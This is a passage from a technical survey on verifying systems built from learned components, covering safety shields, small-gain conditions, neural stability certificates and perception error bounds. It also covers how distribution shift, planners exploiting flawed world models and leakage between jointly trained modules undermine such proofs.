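In this method, the influence serves as an assumption about a component's surroundings. It accounts for the dependence between the rover and the satellite, because the record includes any information the rover's past provides about the satellite. But it describes the other components as they currently behave. If engineers retrain the satellite's controller, they have to recompute the influence, whereas a contract would remain valid after any change that preserves its guarantee.

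The record is also the method's weakness, since it gets longer at every step. After 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ possible records of whether a plan arrived. Congeduti and colleagues therefore train a neural network to predict the influence from the record, and bound the cost of its mistakes. Over h steps with rewards of size at most R, the resulting policy loses at most

2h²R × (worst error in the predicted influence),

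where the error is a sum of absolute differences and "worst" means over all times and all records. With 50 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can't lose more than 50, so the bound is informative only if the worst error is below 0.01.

Nobody can check the worst error over 10¹⁵ records. Congeduti and colleagues also prove a version that uses test data, but it needs many samples for every possible record. In their experiments, they instead measured the average error on test data for the rover task, a network of four road junctions and a firefighting task with two agents. As training reduced the average error, the policies improved, and in the rover task they were close to optimal after six passes through the data. The average error is therefore a good indicator of how well a policy will do, but a low average doesn't rule out large errors on rare records. The test data also came from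 an agent acting at random, which may seldom produce the records a trained agent encounters.

### When local shields compose

A shield is a filter that blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state. Computing one for a large system causes state explosion, especially if the agent can't see its exact state, because the computation then has to cover every set of states the agent might be in.

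Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, compute a separate shield for each region of the state space, such as each quarter of a map. A region's model also includes every state that the agent can reach from it in one step, so that the shield can block an unsafe exit. The agent may take an action only if the shields for all the regions it could be in allow it. Carr and colleagues prove that no permitted run ever reaches an unsafe state, provided that:

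- every state belongs to at least one region;
- each region's model includes all the possible starting states that lie in the region;
- the model contains every move that is possible in reality.

The shields depend only on which moves are possible, not on how likely they are, so hidden correlation affects them less than it affects a calculated probability. If a joint outcome is possible, each variable's part of it is possible too, so a product of exact factors never rules it out. The model of the two computers on one power supply adds two impossible outcomes but omits no real ones, so a shield based on it would block everything it should, though it might also block some actions unnecessarily. Small errors matter more for shields than for calculated probabilities, however. A learned factor whose probabilities are accurate to within 0.001 can still give zero probability to an event that happens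 once in a thousand steps, and a shield that relies on it may then permit an unsafe action.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent always has a permitted action. One region's shield treats a state just across the border as acceptable unless the state itself is unsafe, so it could let the agent enter a state where the next region's shield permits no action. When the agent also has to reach a goal, Carr and colleagues reduce this risk by including each region's entry points among its starting states.

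They tested the method on four simulated tasks, and stopped any computation after 100,000 seconds. These are results for two of the tasks:

| Task | One shield (seconds) | Separate shields (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding traps, 8 by 8 grid | 18 | 5 |
| Avoiding traps, 16 by 16 grid | 6,314 | 1,504 |
| Avoiding traps, 20 by 20 grid | Timed out | 1,605 |
| Evading a robot, 8 by 8 grid | 1,510 | 213 |
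| Evading a robot, 16 by 16 grid | Timed out | 9,601 |

Learning agents without a shield broke the safety rules 3,153 times on average during training, while agents with either kind of shield never did. During training, 75% of runs succeeded with separate shields and 90% with a single shield. After training, 95% succeeded with either. The researchers chose the regions by hand, and suggest that an algorithm could instead look for parts of the state space with few moves between them.

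A multi-agent system divides naturally into one shield per agent, and each shield has to make assumptions about the others. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid circular reasoning by ordering the agents so that each relies only on the guarantees of earlier ones. They describe finding suitable local properties as an art. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets every agent rely on all the others. This is sound because the method computes a fixed point, a set of shields that together preserve all the agents' obligations.

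### Planning with learned factors

Shmueli and Shperberg recently tested a dynamics model whose factors are neural networks. Their system, CA-MAMBA, learns a separate model for each agent in a team. Before predicting an agent's next state, the model receives a message about the previous actions and states of that agent's teammates. The system then draws each agent's next state separately, so it can represent dependence between agents that passes through the messages, but not a disturbance they share within one step. The agents learn mostly from simulated runs of this model, each with a predicted safety cost, such as the number of units lost in a battle in the video game StarCraft.

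The experiments compared CA-MAMBA, under a limit on cost, with two methods that learn without a dynamics model. With the same amount of real experience, CA-MAMBA had a lower real cost in 23 of 24 combinations of a StarCraft task and a limit. But it met only five of the 12 limits that allowed some losses, and no method met a limit of zero.

Shmueli and Shperberg also derive an exact formula for the gap between simulated and real cost. The gap depends on the model's errors averaged over the states that the real system visits, so it can be much smaller than a worst-case bound. But engineers don't know those states until they have run the system. Shmueli and Shperberg considered using the model's error to set a safety margin, but concluded that training data can't provide useful enough error bounds, so they adjust the penalty for cost according to the cost measured in real runs. The learned factors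 were accurate enough to make training much more efficient, but the evidence about safety came from running the whole system.

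## Training components so that their guarantees compose

Engineers can train each component for accuracy under a limit that lets its guarantee combine with the other components' guarantees. When components form a loop, the usual limit is on gain, which is how much a component amplifies a disturbance from input to output.

### Errors that go round a loop

Suppose a car drifts up to 0.8 centimetres further from its planned path for every centimetre of error in its estimated position. The estimate gets worse by up to 0.9 centimetres for every centimetre of drift, because the camera sees a less familiar view. Wind adds up to 1 centimetre to the drift, and image noise adds up to 1 centimetre to the estimation error. Let x be the largest drift during a run and y the largest estimation error. With gains g₁ and g₂ and disturbances d₁ and d₂,

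x ≤ g₁y + d₁ and y ≤ g₂x + d₂.

Substituting the bound on y into the bound on x gives x ≤ g₁g₂x + g₁d₂ + d₁. If g₁g₂ is below 1, it follows that

x ≤ (d₁ + g₁d₂) / (1 − g₁g₂).

For the car, g₁g₂ is 0.72, so the drift is at most 1.8 / 0.28 = 6.4 centimetres. Swapping the two components in the formula gives an estimation error of at most 6.8 centimetres. Without feedback, each error would be at most 1 centimetre.

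Control engineers call the requirement that g₁g₂ be below 1 the small-gain condition. If the perception gain rises from 0.9 to 1.3, the product is 1.04. An error can grow by 4% on each trip round the loop and double in 18 trips, so the gains give no bound on it. One gain may exceed 1 if the other is small enough, as with 1.5 and 0.5, whose product is 0.75. A product above 1 doesn't prove that the car is unsafe, because the gains are worst cases that may never occur together.

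This argument is sound even though each bound relies on the other, because the condition excludes loops that can sustain an error by themselves. In the earlier example of an unsound circular proof, where x = y and y = x, both gains are 1 and the condition fails. The derivation also needs x to be finite, because subtracting an infinite quantity from both sides proves nothing. In discrete time, x is finite after any finite number of steps, and the bound is the same for every number of steps. In continuous time, engineers have to separately rule out errors that become infinite in finite time.

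For many components, let Γ be the matrix whose entry γᵢⱼ is the gain from component j to component i. The errors and disturbances become vectors, with x ≤ Γx + d. If every eigenvalue of Γ has absolute value below 1, then

x ≤ (I − Γ)⁻¹d = d + Γd + Γ²d + …,

where each term adds the effect of one more pass through the network. A stricter test is that every row of Γ sums to at most 1 − ε for some positive ε. Each component's engineer can check one row, and no error then exceeds the largest disturbance divided by ε, however many components there are.

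The stricter row test matters for long chains. Suppose each truck in a convoy reacts only to the one in front and amplifies that truck's speed changes by 5%. There is no loop, so all the eigenvalues are zero and every error is bounded. But a small speed change by the leader can grow to 131 times its size a hundred trucks back. The row test guarantees that the convoy is string stable, meaning that disturbances don't grow along it.

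### Finding assumptions that match

The car's two bounds form a pair of contracts. The drift stays below 6.4 centimetres if the estimation error stays below 6.8, and vice versa. Monir, Ait Si and colleagues (2025), in *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, compute matching contracts for more general requirements by calculating how large a disturbance each component tolerates.

Take two neighbouring rooms that both start within 1 degree of their target temperatures. Room 1 must stay within 1 degree and room 2 within 2 degrees. At each step, a room halves its own deviation, but room 1 picks up 0.4 times room 2's deviation and room 2 picks up 0.3 times room 1's. Over a long run, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

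1. Room 1 tolerates a disturbance of 0.5 degrees per step, because half of 1 degree plus 0.5 is 1 degree.
2. The disturbance is 0.4 times room 2's deviation, so room 2 must now stay within 1.25 degrees instead of 2.
3. To do that, room 2 tolerates a disturbance of 0.625 degrees per step.
4. This would allow room 1 to deviate by 2.08 degrees. Its own limit is already stricter, so nothing changes and the algorithm stops.

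Monir and colleagues prove that the contracts are correct whenever the algorithm stops, and that no larger assumptions would work among those that limit only the size of the disturbance. If both rooms picked up 0.6 times the other's deviation, room 2 would have to stay within 0.83 degrees. But it may start 1 degree off, so no such contracts exist. The gains are then 0.6 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.2 each, with a product of 1.44.

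The method needs the equations of each component. For learned components, the gain is something that training can change.

### Networks with a built-in bound

Ordinary training minimizes prediction error and may produce a network with any gain. *Unconstrained learning of networked nonlinear systems via free parametrization* (Massai, Saccani and colleagues, 2023) uses networks that satisfy a gain bound for every setting of their trainable parameters, so training can't violate it. Each component is a recurrent equilibrium network, an existing type of network whose gain limit an engineer can set. If the limit is γ and two input sequences differ by some amount, the outputs differ by at most γ times that amount.

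Massai and colleagues point out that connecting several such networks can still produce a system with no bound. They therefore derive a formula that sets each component's gain from the wiring and from a target gain γ_M for the whole system. Their test system has three water tanks in a ring, where each tank receives water from one other. For this wiring, the formula becomes

γᵢ² ≤ ½ × γ_M² / (γ_M² + 1).

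For a target of 1, the formula allows each component a gain of up to 0.5. The small-gain calculation gives the same limit, since x ≤ 0.5(x + d) implies x ≤ d. For a target of 10, the formula allows a gain of only 0.70, although 0.91 would be safe, so it rules out some acceptable models.

On noisy data from simulated tanks, three connected networks predicted the water levels better than either one large network of the same type or a standard recurrent network, and did so with far fewer parameters. But the connected model's structure also encoded which tank feeds which, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gain limit reduces accuracy. The limit must reduce accuracy when a real component's gain exceeds it, because no setting of the parameters can reproduce that component. The bound also applies only to the learned model and doesn't make the real tanks more stable.

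Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, build in a limit on energy instead of gain. In their networks, the state x changes at the rate

(J − R)∇H(x) + Gu,

where H is the stored energy, J moves energy between variables, R removes it, and Gu is the effect of the control input u. Training adjusts H, R and G, while J is known in advance. J equals minus its own transpose, which means that it can't create energy. The network computes R as a matrix times its own transpose, which means that it can't add any. So whatever the weights are, the stored energy never rises faster than the outside world supplies it.

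To connect several models, Neary and Topcu add the models' energies and represent the connections with a matrix C, which also equals minus its own transpose. Energy that leaves one component through a connection must therefore enter another, so the combined model obeys the same limit with no condition on gains. They trained models of two separate masses, each with a spring and a damper, and accurately predicted the motion of the coupled pair without any data from it. When C was unknown, they could learn it from far less data on the coupled system than a new model would need.

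The energy limit keeps the motion bounded only if H has a minimum and rises as the state moves away from it, and a general neural network for H may not have this shape. The format suits parts that exchange energy, such as springs and electrical circuits, but not the link from a classifier to a brake, where a wrong label can change the braking force while transferring almost no energy.

### Stability certificates for whole networks

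A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the system runs, which proves that the system approaches the target. A single Lyapunov function for a hundred trucks would need the states of all of them as inputs. *Computing Lyapunov functions using deep neural networks* (2020) uses small-gain conditions to justify building that function from separate functions, one for each subsystem.

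Zhang, Xiu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems*, train these separate functions together with the controllers. For each subsystem i, the function Vᵢ and the controller use only that subsystem's state. The certificate's main condition is that Vᵢ must fall at a rate proportional to its size whenever it is at least χ times the largest value among the subsystem's neighbours, where χ is a number below 1. The subsystem with the largest value in the network always meets this threshold, so its value is always falling. The largest value therefore shrinks towards zero, and so do the others, since they cannot exceed it.

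The trainable form of χ always lies between 0 and 1. The condition is harder to train, because gradient descent can't work directly with an "if … then" statement. Zhang and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of two penalties, one for meeting the "if" part and one for failing the "then" part, although the condition holds if either penalty is zero.

In their convoy task, each truck must stay midway between its neighbours. They trained on five trucks, and the three in the middle shared one controller and one certificate function. They prove that a valid certificate for five trucks extends to any longer convoy, since each middle truck has the same kind of neighbours. They then ran the controllers on 100 trucks without retraining, and ran controllers trained on four drones in a formation of 100. In these large systems, the tracking error was up to 75% lower than with reinforcement learning. Training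 one central controller for 100 drones would have taken about 250 hours.

On small systems, the composed approach had the highest reward in three of four tasks. In the fourth, a network of five small power grids, it scored 2,027, compared with 2,235 for a reinforcement learning method that uses one Lyapunov function for the whole system. So giving each component its own certificate caused little loss of performance. But Zhang and colleagues tested the certificates only on samples and describe them as candidates. The extension to longer convoys requires a valid certificate, so the results for 100 trucks are experimental evidence, not a proof.

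Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, add the missing verification and aim for string stability. For a disturbance dᵢ, their condition on one step is

Vᵢ(next state) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(current state) + ψ|dᵢ|,

where the sum includes i itself and its neighbours, and ψ is the gain from the disturbance. Training adjusts the gains γᵢⱼ too, and rescales each row so that it sums to 1 − ε. The largest value in the network then shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ε per step, apart from new disturbances, and in the long run stays below ψ|d|/ε for any number of agents, where |d| is the largest disturbance.

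The verifier checks this condition on a learned dynamics model, so Zhou and colleagues require it to hold with a margin. The margin is the model's largest possible error times the steepest slope of Vᵢ. To bound the model's error, they measure it on a grid of states and add the most it could grow between grid points. This requires a known limit on how sharply the real dynamics change. The grid is also subject to state explosion.

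Whenever the verifier finds a counterexample, they add 20 slightly altered copies of it to the training data and train again. The convoy needed two rounds, the drones three and the power grids six. This table gives the total time for training and verification, with a limit of four hours:

| System | Agents | Every agent separately | One agent of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,108 s |
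| Convoy | 50 | Timed out | 1,108 s |
| Drones | 6 | Timed out | 1,200 s |
| Drones | 20 | Timed out | 1,210 s |
| Power grids | 10 | Timed out | 920 s |
| Power grids | 50 | Timed out | 1,051 s |

Fifty vehicles take no longer to verify than ten because the method checks only one vehicle from each group with the same dynamics and the same kind of neighbours. Real trucks differ in weight and brakes, but Zhou and colleagues prove that checking the extreme values of these parameters is enough if each Vᵢ is convex and the next state depends linearly on the parameters.

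Zhou and colleagues also simulated a convoy whose speed was disturbed by a slow wave, and measured how much the wave grew from one vehicle to the next. A wave of 7 metres per second grew by a factor of 4.61 under the original controller and 1.12 under one trained by Zhang and colleagues' method. Under the verified controller, the factor was 0.993, so the wave shrank slightly. Zhang and colleagues' certificate concerns whether the convoy settles, so the wave can still grow along the way. Zhou and colleagues' training penalizes changes to the original controller, and they report only a minimal loss of control performance.

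### From perception error to a safe path

The certificates for convoys assume that each controller knows its own state. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, cover robots that estimate their state from images. They bound two distances that affect each other: c, between the planned and the true state, and e, between the true and the estimated state. Their inequalities have the form

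rate of change of c ≤ −λ₁c + Le + a,
rate of change of e ≤ −λ₂e + Kc + b.

The controller pulls the robot towards its plan at rate λ₁, and the estimator pulls the estimate towards the true state at rate λ₂. L measures how much an error in the estimate affects the controller. The term a covers disturbances to the motion, and b covers these disturbances as well as image noise and the perception network's error.

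These inequalities describe a feedback loop with gains L/λ₁ and K/λ₂, so over a long run the bounds settle only if LK is less than λ₁λ₂. K depends on how engineers bound the perception error. A single bound for the whole region makes K zero but is often loose. A bound for the states near the planned path can be tighter, but it grows with the robot's possible distance from the path, which makes K positive. Chou and colleagues also offer a third bound, the largest training error near the path plus a fixed buffer, which keeps K at zero without using the worst error in the whole region.

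Integrating the inequalities along a path gives a tube that should contain the robot. The planner builds a tree of possible movements and discards any whose tube touches an obstacle or leaves the region where the perception data and the controller are reliable. Chou and colleagues also choose the controller and the estimator to make the tubes narrow.

Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car, quadrotor and robot arm, all using camera images. They trained the car's perception network on 250,000 images. With the full method, the car's distance from its plan fell on average to 17.5% of its starting value. It grew to 17.5 times its starting value with a planner that ignored the limits of the reliable region, and to 1.5 times with one that assumed perfect estimates. A few extreme runs dominate the larger averages. The guarantee is probabilistic because L and the perception bounds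 are estimated from data. The chosen confidence level is exact only with unlimited samples.

### Latent models with a measured error

Some learned dynamics models predict a compressed (latent) state instead of images or positions. An encoder network maps each observation to one of a limited number of latent states, and a second network predicts the next one. Because this number is finite, a model checker can analyse the model. The result is useful only with a bound on the abstraction error, the difference between the model's predictions and the latent states that the real system produces.

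The simple bound for factored models assumed a worst-case error over all states, which nobody can measure for a neural network. If the policy is fixed, an average error is enough. Let ε be the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next latent state, averaged over the steps of real runs under that policy. The earlier bound of Tε for T steps still holds if the model and the real system start in the same latent state, because the chance that they first differ at a given step is at most the average error at that step. With an ε of 0.0001 and 200 steps, the model's collision probability is within two percentage points of the true one. This assumes that the policy uses only the latent state and that the latent state shows whether a collision has occurred.

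The average no longer applies once the policy changes. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* gives the example of a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot may discover a rarely visited shortcut that looks advantageous. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data contains no forklifts there. The paper describes current error estimates as conservative and often static, and proposes updating them continuously so that the verifier can treat the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has enough data.

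Much of the paper is a proposal of this kind, and it reports no experiments. It cites existing results on models with a measurable error and on methods that combine verified local policies into a correct overall strategy. It also cites safe policy improvement, which considers every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is better in all of them. Theorems now extend safe policy improvement to deep reinforcement learning, but they don't yet come with practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

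The larger idea is a world model that persists across tasks, with a reliability estimate for each part. When a robot encounters something new, a language model would write a small program describing the situation, a model checker would check the program against the specification, and the language model would revise it. A successful check would show that the program meets the specification, but data would still be needed to establish whether the program matches the warehouse.

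### Contracts between learned policies

A plan can also consist of separately trained policies, one for each step. The policies compose if each one works from every state in which the previous one might stop. Klukas and Neary (2026) require this in the contract in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*.

Their main example is a maze in which a knight, a king and a rook move as in chess. They press coloured plates to open gates until the king can reach a throne. A diagram of the task, given in advance, lists the events that must happen and their possible orders. For each event, the method derives two sets:

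- The goal set contains the states in which the event has happened, such as those with the knight on the blue plate.
- The entry set contains the goal states of every event that can come just before it, and the starting state if it can come first.

A contract requires a policy to reach the goal set within a time limit, with probability at least p, from every state in the entry set. Because p holds even from the worst entry state, an engineer can multiply the probabilities along a plan, as in Watson and colleagues' acceleration rules. A plan of six steps at 99% each succeeds with probability at least 94%. An engineer can replace any policy with another that meets the same contract, even one for a different piece.

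The training algorithm chooses which piece handles each event and sets the required probabilities so that the team reaches its overall target with as little further training as possible. It then trains the weakest policies, measures them again and repeats. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king succeeded at its first plate only 1% of the time, so the algorithm switched to another route and reassigned several events. By 2.75 million steps, the six policies on this route had estimated success rates between 98% and 100%, with a product of about 96%.

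In three other grid tasks, with five training runs each, every final test episode succeeded. Comparable methods took 7 to 11 times as long to train. In some tasks, episodes were somewhat longer because only one event is in progress at a time.

The measured success rates are not yet guarantees, because Klukas and Neary estimate them from runs that start in the entry set and acknowledge that such estimates don't bound the worst case. In a grid, "the knight is on the blue plate" fixes the knight's position exactly, so the estimate may be close to the worst case. But a robot arm that has "grasped the cup" could be in many positions, and the next policy might fail from the ones where the arm usually stops. Pomalapally and colleagues met this handover problem with road segments. The proof also assumes that pieces waiting for their turn don't affect the active ones, which is true in the grid because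 several pieces can share a square.

### Certifying parts of a world model

A plan uses only some of a world model, so certifying those parts may be enough. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that general agents can't be reliable everywhere. It considers agents that choose each action using only the current state and the goal. It proves that if such an agent isn't optimal, its success rate will fall short of the best possible by any chosen fraction below 100% on some sufficiently long goal. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound when a goal repeats the same task many times.

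Lu and colleagues therefore certify single transitions, such as whether pressing a button opens a door. They estimate the transition probability implied by the agent's choices between goals. Suppose the button works with probability 0.73 and the agent must press it nine times. The agent can aim for exactly r successes or exactly r + 1, and its first action shows which it has chosen. The larger number is more likely when (r + 1)/10 is below 0.73, so a perfect agent chooses the larger number up to r = 6 and the smaller one from r = 7. This switch places the probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and the estimate is the midpoint, (7 + 0.5)/10 = 0.75.

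For n presses, and an agent whose success rate on these goals is within a fraction δ of the best possible, they prove that the estimate of a transition probability P is wrong by at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For the button, with 99 presses and a δ of 5%, this is 0.017. Earlier work needed good performance on all goals and had an error that shrank as 1/√n, whereas the first term here shrinks as 1/n.

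The certificate is less useful for exploring an unknown environment than this suggests. The algorithm takes the true probability of a transition as an input, and certifies the transition only if that probability lies in the interval implied by the agent's choices. An auditor must therefore already know the probability, for instance from a simulator, and learns whether the agent acts in accordance with it. The errors also add up when a plan uses many transitions. If a plan needs 20 different buttons to work, each with an error of up to 0.017, its predicted chance of success could be wrong by about a third. If one of those buttons can lead to a state with no certified transitions, the planner has to count that outcome as a failure.

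## Entanglement between components and how it invalidates a proof

If a system fails despite a proof by a sound rule, one of the premises was false. With entangled components, that premise often looked well supported because engineers had measured an error rate or tested a controller. Their results were correct under the test conditions, but another component then changed those conditions in a way that no contract mentioned.

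Sometimes components depend on each other only because of a shared cause, such as darkness. They can also create the dependence themselves, through the feedback loop, the planner's search, joint training, updates, or other people's reactions to a plan.

### The loop changes the data

Li and colleagues estimate AutoLand's conformance as an average over sampled states. The premise that this average still applies in operation fails because a new controller changes which states the vehicle visits, which can change the error rate even if the network stays the same.

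Suppose a network is wrong half the time on wet bends and always right elsewhere. If wet bends make up 1% of the recorded images, the measured error rate is 0.5%. If a new controller takes winding roads and the vehicle spends 20% of its time on wet bends, the error rate in operation is 10%. In general, if no kind of state is more than c times as common in operation as in the recordings (here c is 20), the error rate in operation is at most c times the measured one.

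Li and colleagues' survey of 104 papers gives "no distribution shift" as an example of an assumption that engineers can state and test. Under this assumption, observations in operation follow the same distribution as the training and calibration data.

Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions, has the best-known theory of this problem. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proves a bound on the learner's cost that grows with the square of the run's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) contrasts this bound with one that can grow linearly. Let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, and let each of T steps cost between 0 and 1.

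- If ε is the error rate in the states that the expert visits, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.
- If ε is the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, the excess is at most uTε. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

With 1,000 steps and an ε of 0.0001, the first bound is 100. If the expert can always recover at a cost of at most 5, the second is 0.5.

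The T² factor arises because a mistake can come at any of T steps and affect up to T more. After the first mistake, the learner may be in a state that the expert never visits, where ε does not bound its error, so it could incur the maximum loss at every remaining step.

Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Suppose it is wrong 0.1% of the time when given the correct previous item. In use, it receives its own last prediction instead, so after one mistake its predictions can stay wrong until a second mistake reverses the first. Over 1,000 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives an average of 284 mistakes, compared with one if the program always received the correct previous item.

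The linear bound depends on u being small. u doesn't grow with T if the expert can return to normal driving within a few steps, but it can be as large as T if a single mistake can ruin the rest of the run. In that case, the second bound is no better than the first.

The probability of a crash has a tighter bound than these, because a crash counts only once. Suppose engineers record images while the controller drives using the true positions, and find that the network's estimate would have changed the command in a fraction ε of steps. Using the network then raises the probability of a crash within T steps by at most Tε, as with errors in a learned dynamics model. Recordings of a human driver or an older controller don't give this bound.

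Ross and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the current policy, has the expert give the right action in every state it visits, adds these examples to the training data and trains again. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an excess cost of at most uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best available policy on the states visited in all the rounds. This takes a lot of the expert's time, much of it spent on states that only the early, bad policies reach. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also proves that in the worst case, algorithms that can query the expert do no better than simple copying.

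A different safeguard is to let the policy stop. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives guarantees for a learner that can abstain, even if its environment changes arbitrarily after training. The method needs unlabelled runs from the new environment and, like the taxiing monitor, a safe way to stop.

### Searching a flawed model

A planner uses a learned model to predict the outcomes of many possible actions, then chooses the action with the best predicted outcome. The model's test error is an average over recorded actions, so a proof that uses it assumes that the chosen action is no more likely than a recorded one to have a wrong prediction, but the planner's search makes this assumption false.

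Suppose a warehouse robot chooses the route with the shortest predicted time, and its predictor is right for 99% of the routes in the logs. The other 1% go through a closed glass door that the predictor models as open. It predicts 10 seconds for these routes, while every usable route takes at least 20, so the robot picks a glass-door route whenever one is available. If one is always available, the robot fails every time, even though its predictor is 99% accurate on the logs.

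If instead each candidate independently has a 1% chance of being such a route, the robot becomes less safe as it compares more candidates. It picks a bad route 9.6% of the time when it compares 10, 63% when it compares 100, and 95% when it compares 300.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, gave an early demonstration with a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. They trained a small controller entirely inside a learned model of the game. In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the model's monsters from shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's predictions are, and measured how many steps the controller survived:

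| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with almost perfect scores in the model did no better in the real game than a random policy, which survived 210 steps. More randomness in the model made its errors harder to exploit, but too much made the task too hard to learn. Finding the best amount of randomness required tests in the real game.

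Later models have the same problem. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested published latent world models with standard planners in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. One planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples new sequences around those, for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues executed the plan from every round, which shows when the search abandons a plan that works. On a task of moving through a door between two rooms, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling.

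In seven of the 13 tested combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%, so some planners can search a flawed model fairly safely. The models' predictions were almost no help in detecting failure. In the two-room task, the predicted cost separated failing plans from successful ones with a score of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Many failures also remained when actions were limited to the range of the training data, because a sequence of ordinary actions can still have a wrong prediction.

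Robots usually replan after carrying out part of a plan, which repairs many failures. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), two models with their standard planner failed in 179 of 600 navigation episodes after one round of planning and in 33 after three. Even with replanning, the results still depended heavily on the planner. When Yin and colleagues kept three models fixed and changed only how the planner sampled actions, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. In some of the avoided failures, the old planner had probably missed a good plan rather than preferred a bad one.

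The same change in sampling made another planner worse at pushing a block. With that planner, 35.4% of the movements went beyond the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for the standard planner. A contract for a world model therefore has to specify which action sequences it covers, or which planner will use the model.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. It proves that when the set of policies is rich enough, every model is exploitable except in trivial cases or when the model ranks all policies correctly. The theorem doesn't imply that a planner will find such a pair of policies or that the difference will matter.

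The paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before large reversals become possible. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality for any state and action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reversals of more than ε in both rankings are impossible if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. A model 100 times more accurate raises it only to 101 steps. The bound holds for whatever the planner chooses, but only because δ is the worst-case error, and sampling can't measure a worst case.

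One remedy is to retrain the model on the planner's failures, much as DAgger does for a policy. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model predicted that a robot arm had picked up a cube when the gripper had missed it. Retraining on such failures raised success on the harder version of the task from 83.4% to 88.6%, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with a second model. The paper leaves open when the planner will exploit the model's errors again. *SAFER* (2026), a planning method for driving, stages likely failures offline for an expert to annotate, then keeps refitting the model on the states the planner reaches.

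Tian and colleagues instead add a check to the search. A small network estimates the total of the actions between two consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match this estimate. In the two-room task, the check raised the success rate from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. But about a quarter of the plans still failed, so the check doesn't supply the missing premise.

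### Modules trained together

Suppose a perception network reports the distance to the car ahead, and its contract allows an error of up to 10 centimetres. During joint training with the controller, the network learns to report 5 centimetres less when the other car's brake lights are on, and the controller learns to brake in response to that sudden drop. The network still meets its contract. If engineers replace it with a perfectly accurate network, the new one also meets the contract, but the controller no longer receives the brake-light signal.

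The proof still holds after the replacement if the engineers verified the controller for every estimate within 10 centimetres of the truth. It fails if they tested the controller only with the original network, because the premise covers every network that meets the contract.

Research on concept bottleneck models has studied this effect, which it calls leakage. These classifiers first predict labelled concepts from an image, such as "has wings", and then predict the answer from the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

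I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the answer and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces leakage to the training goal, which requires each variable to predict its label but doesn't stop it from carrying anything else. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), joint training has caused significant leakage even between concepts that researchers had explicitly decorrelated.

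Measuring the interface's accuracy can't rule out leakage, because even accurate concepts can leak, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two better tests. One shuffles the concepts so that their meanings no longer help, and any accuracy above chance is then leakage. The other replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the classifier was relying on something other than the concepts' meanings. The paper's new model passed both tests, but an older type of model leaked strongly.

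Engineers could apply the second test to a vehicle by giving its controller the true distances and checking whether the vehicle drives worse. This resembles the check with perfect perception for the taxiing aircraft, but the purpose here is to find out whether the controller depends on the perception network's errors.

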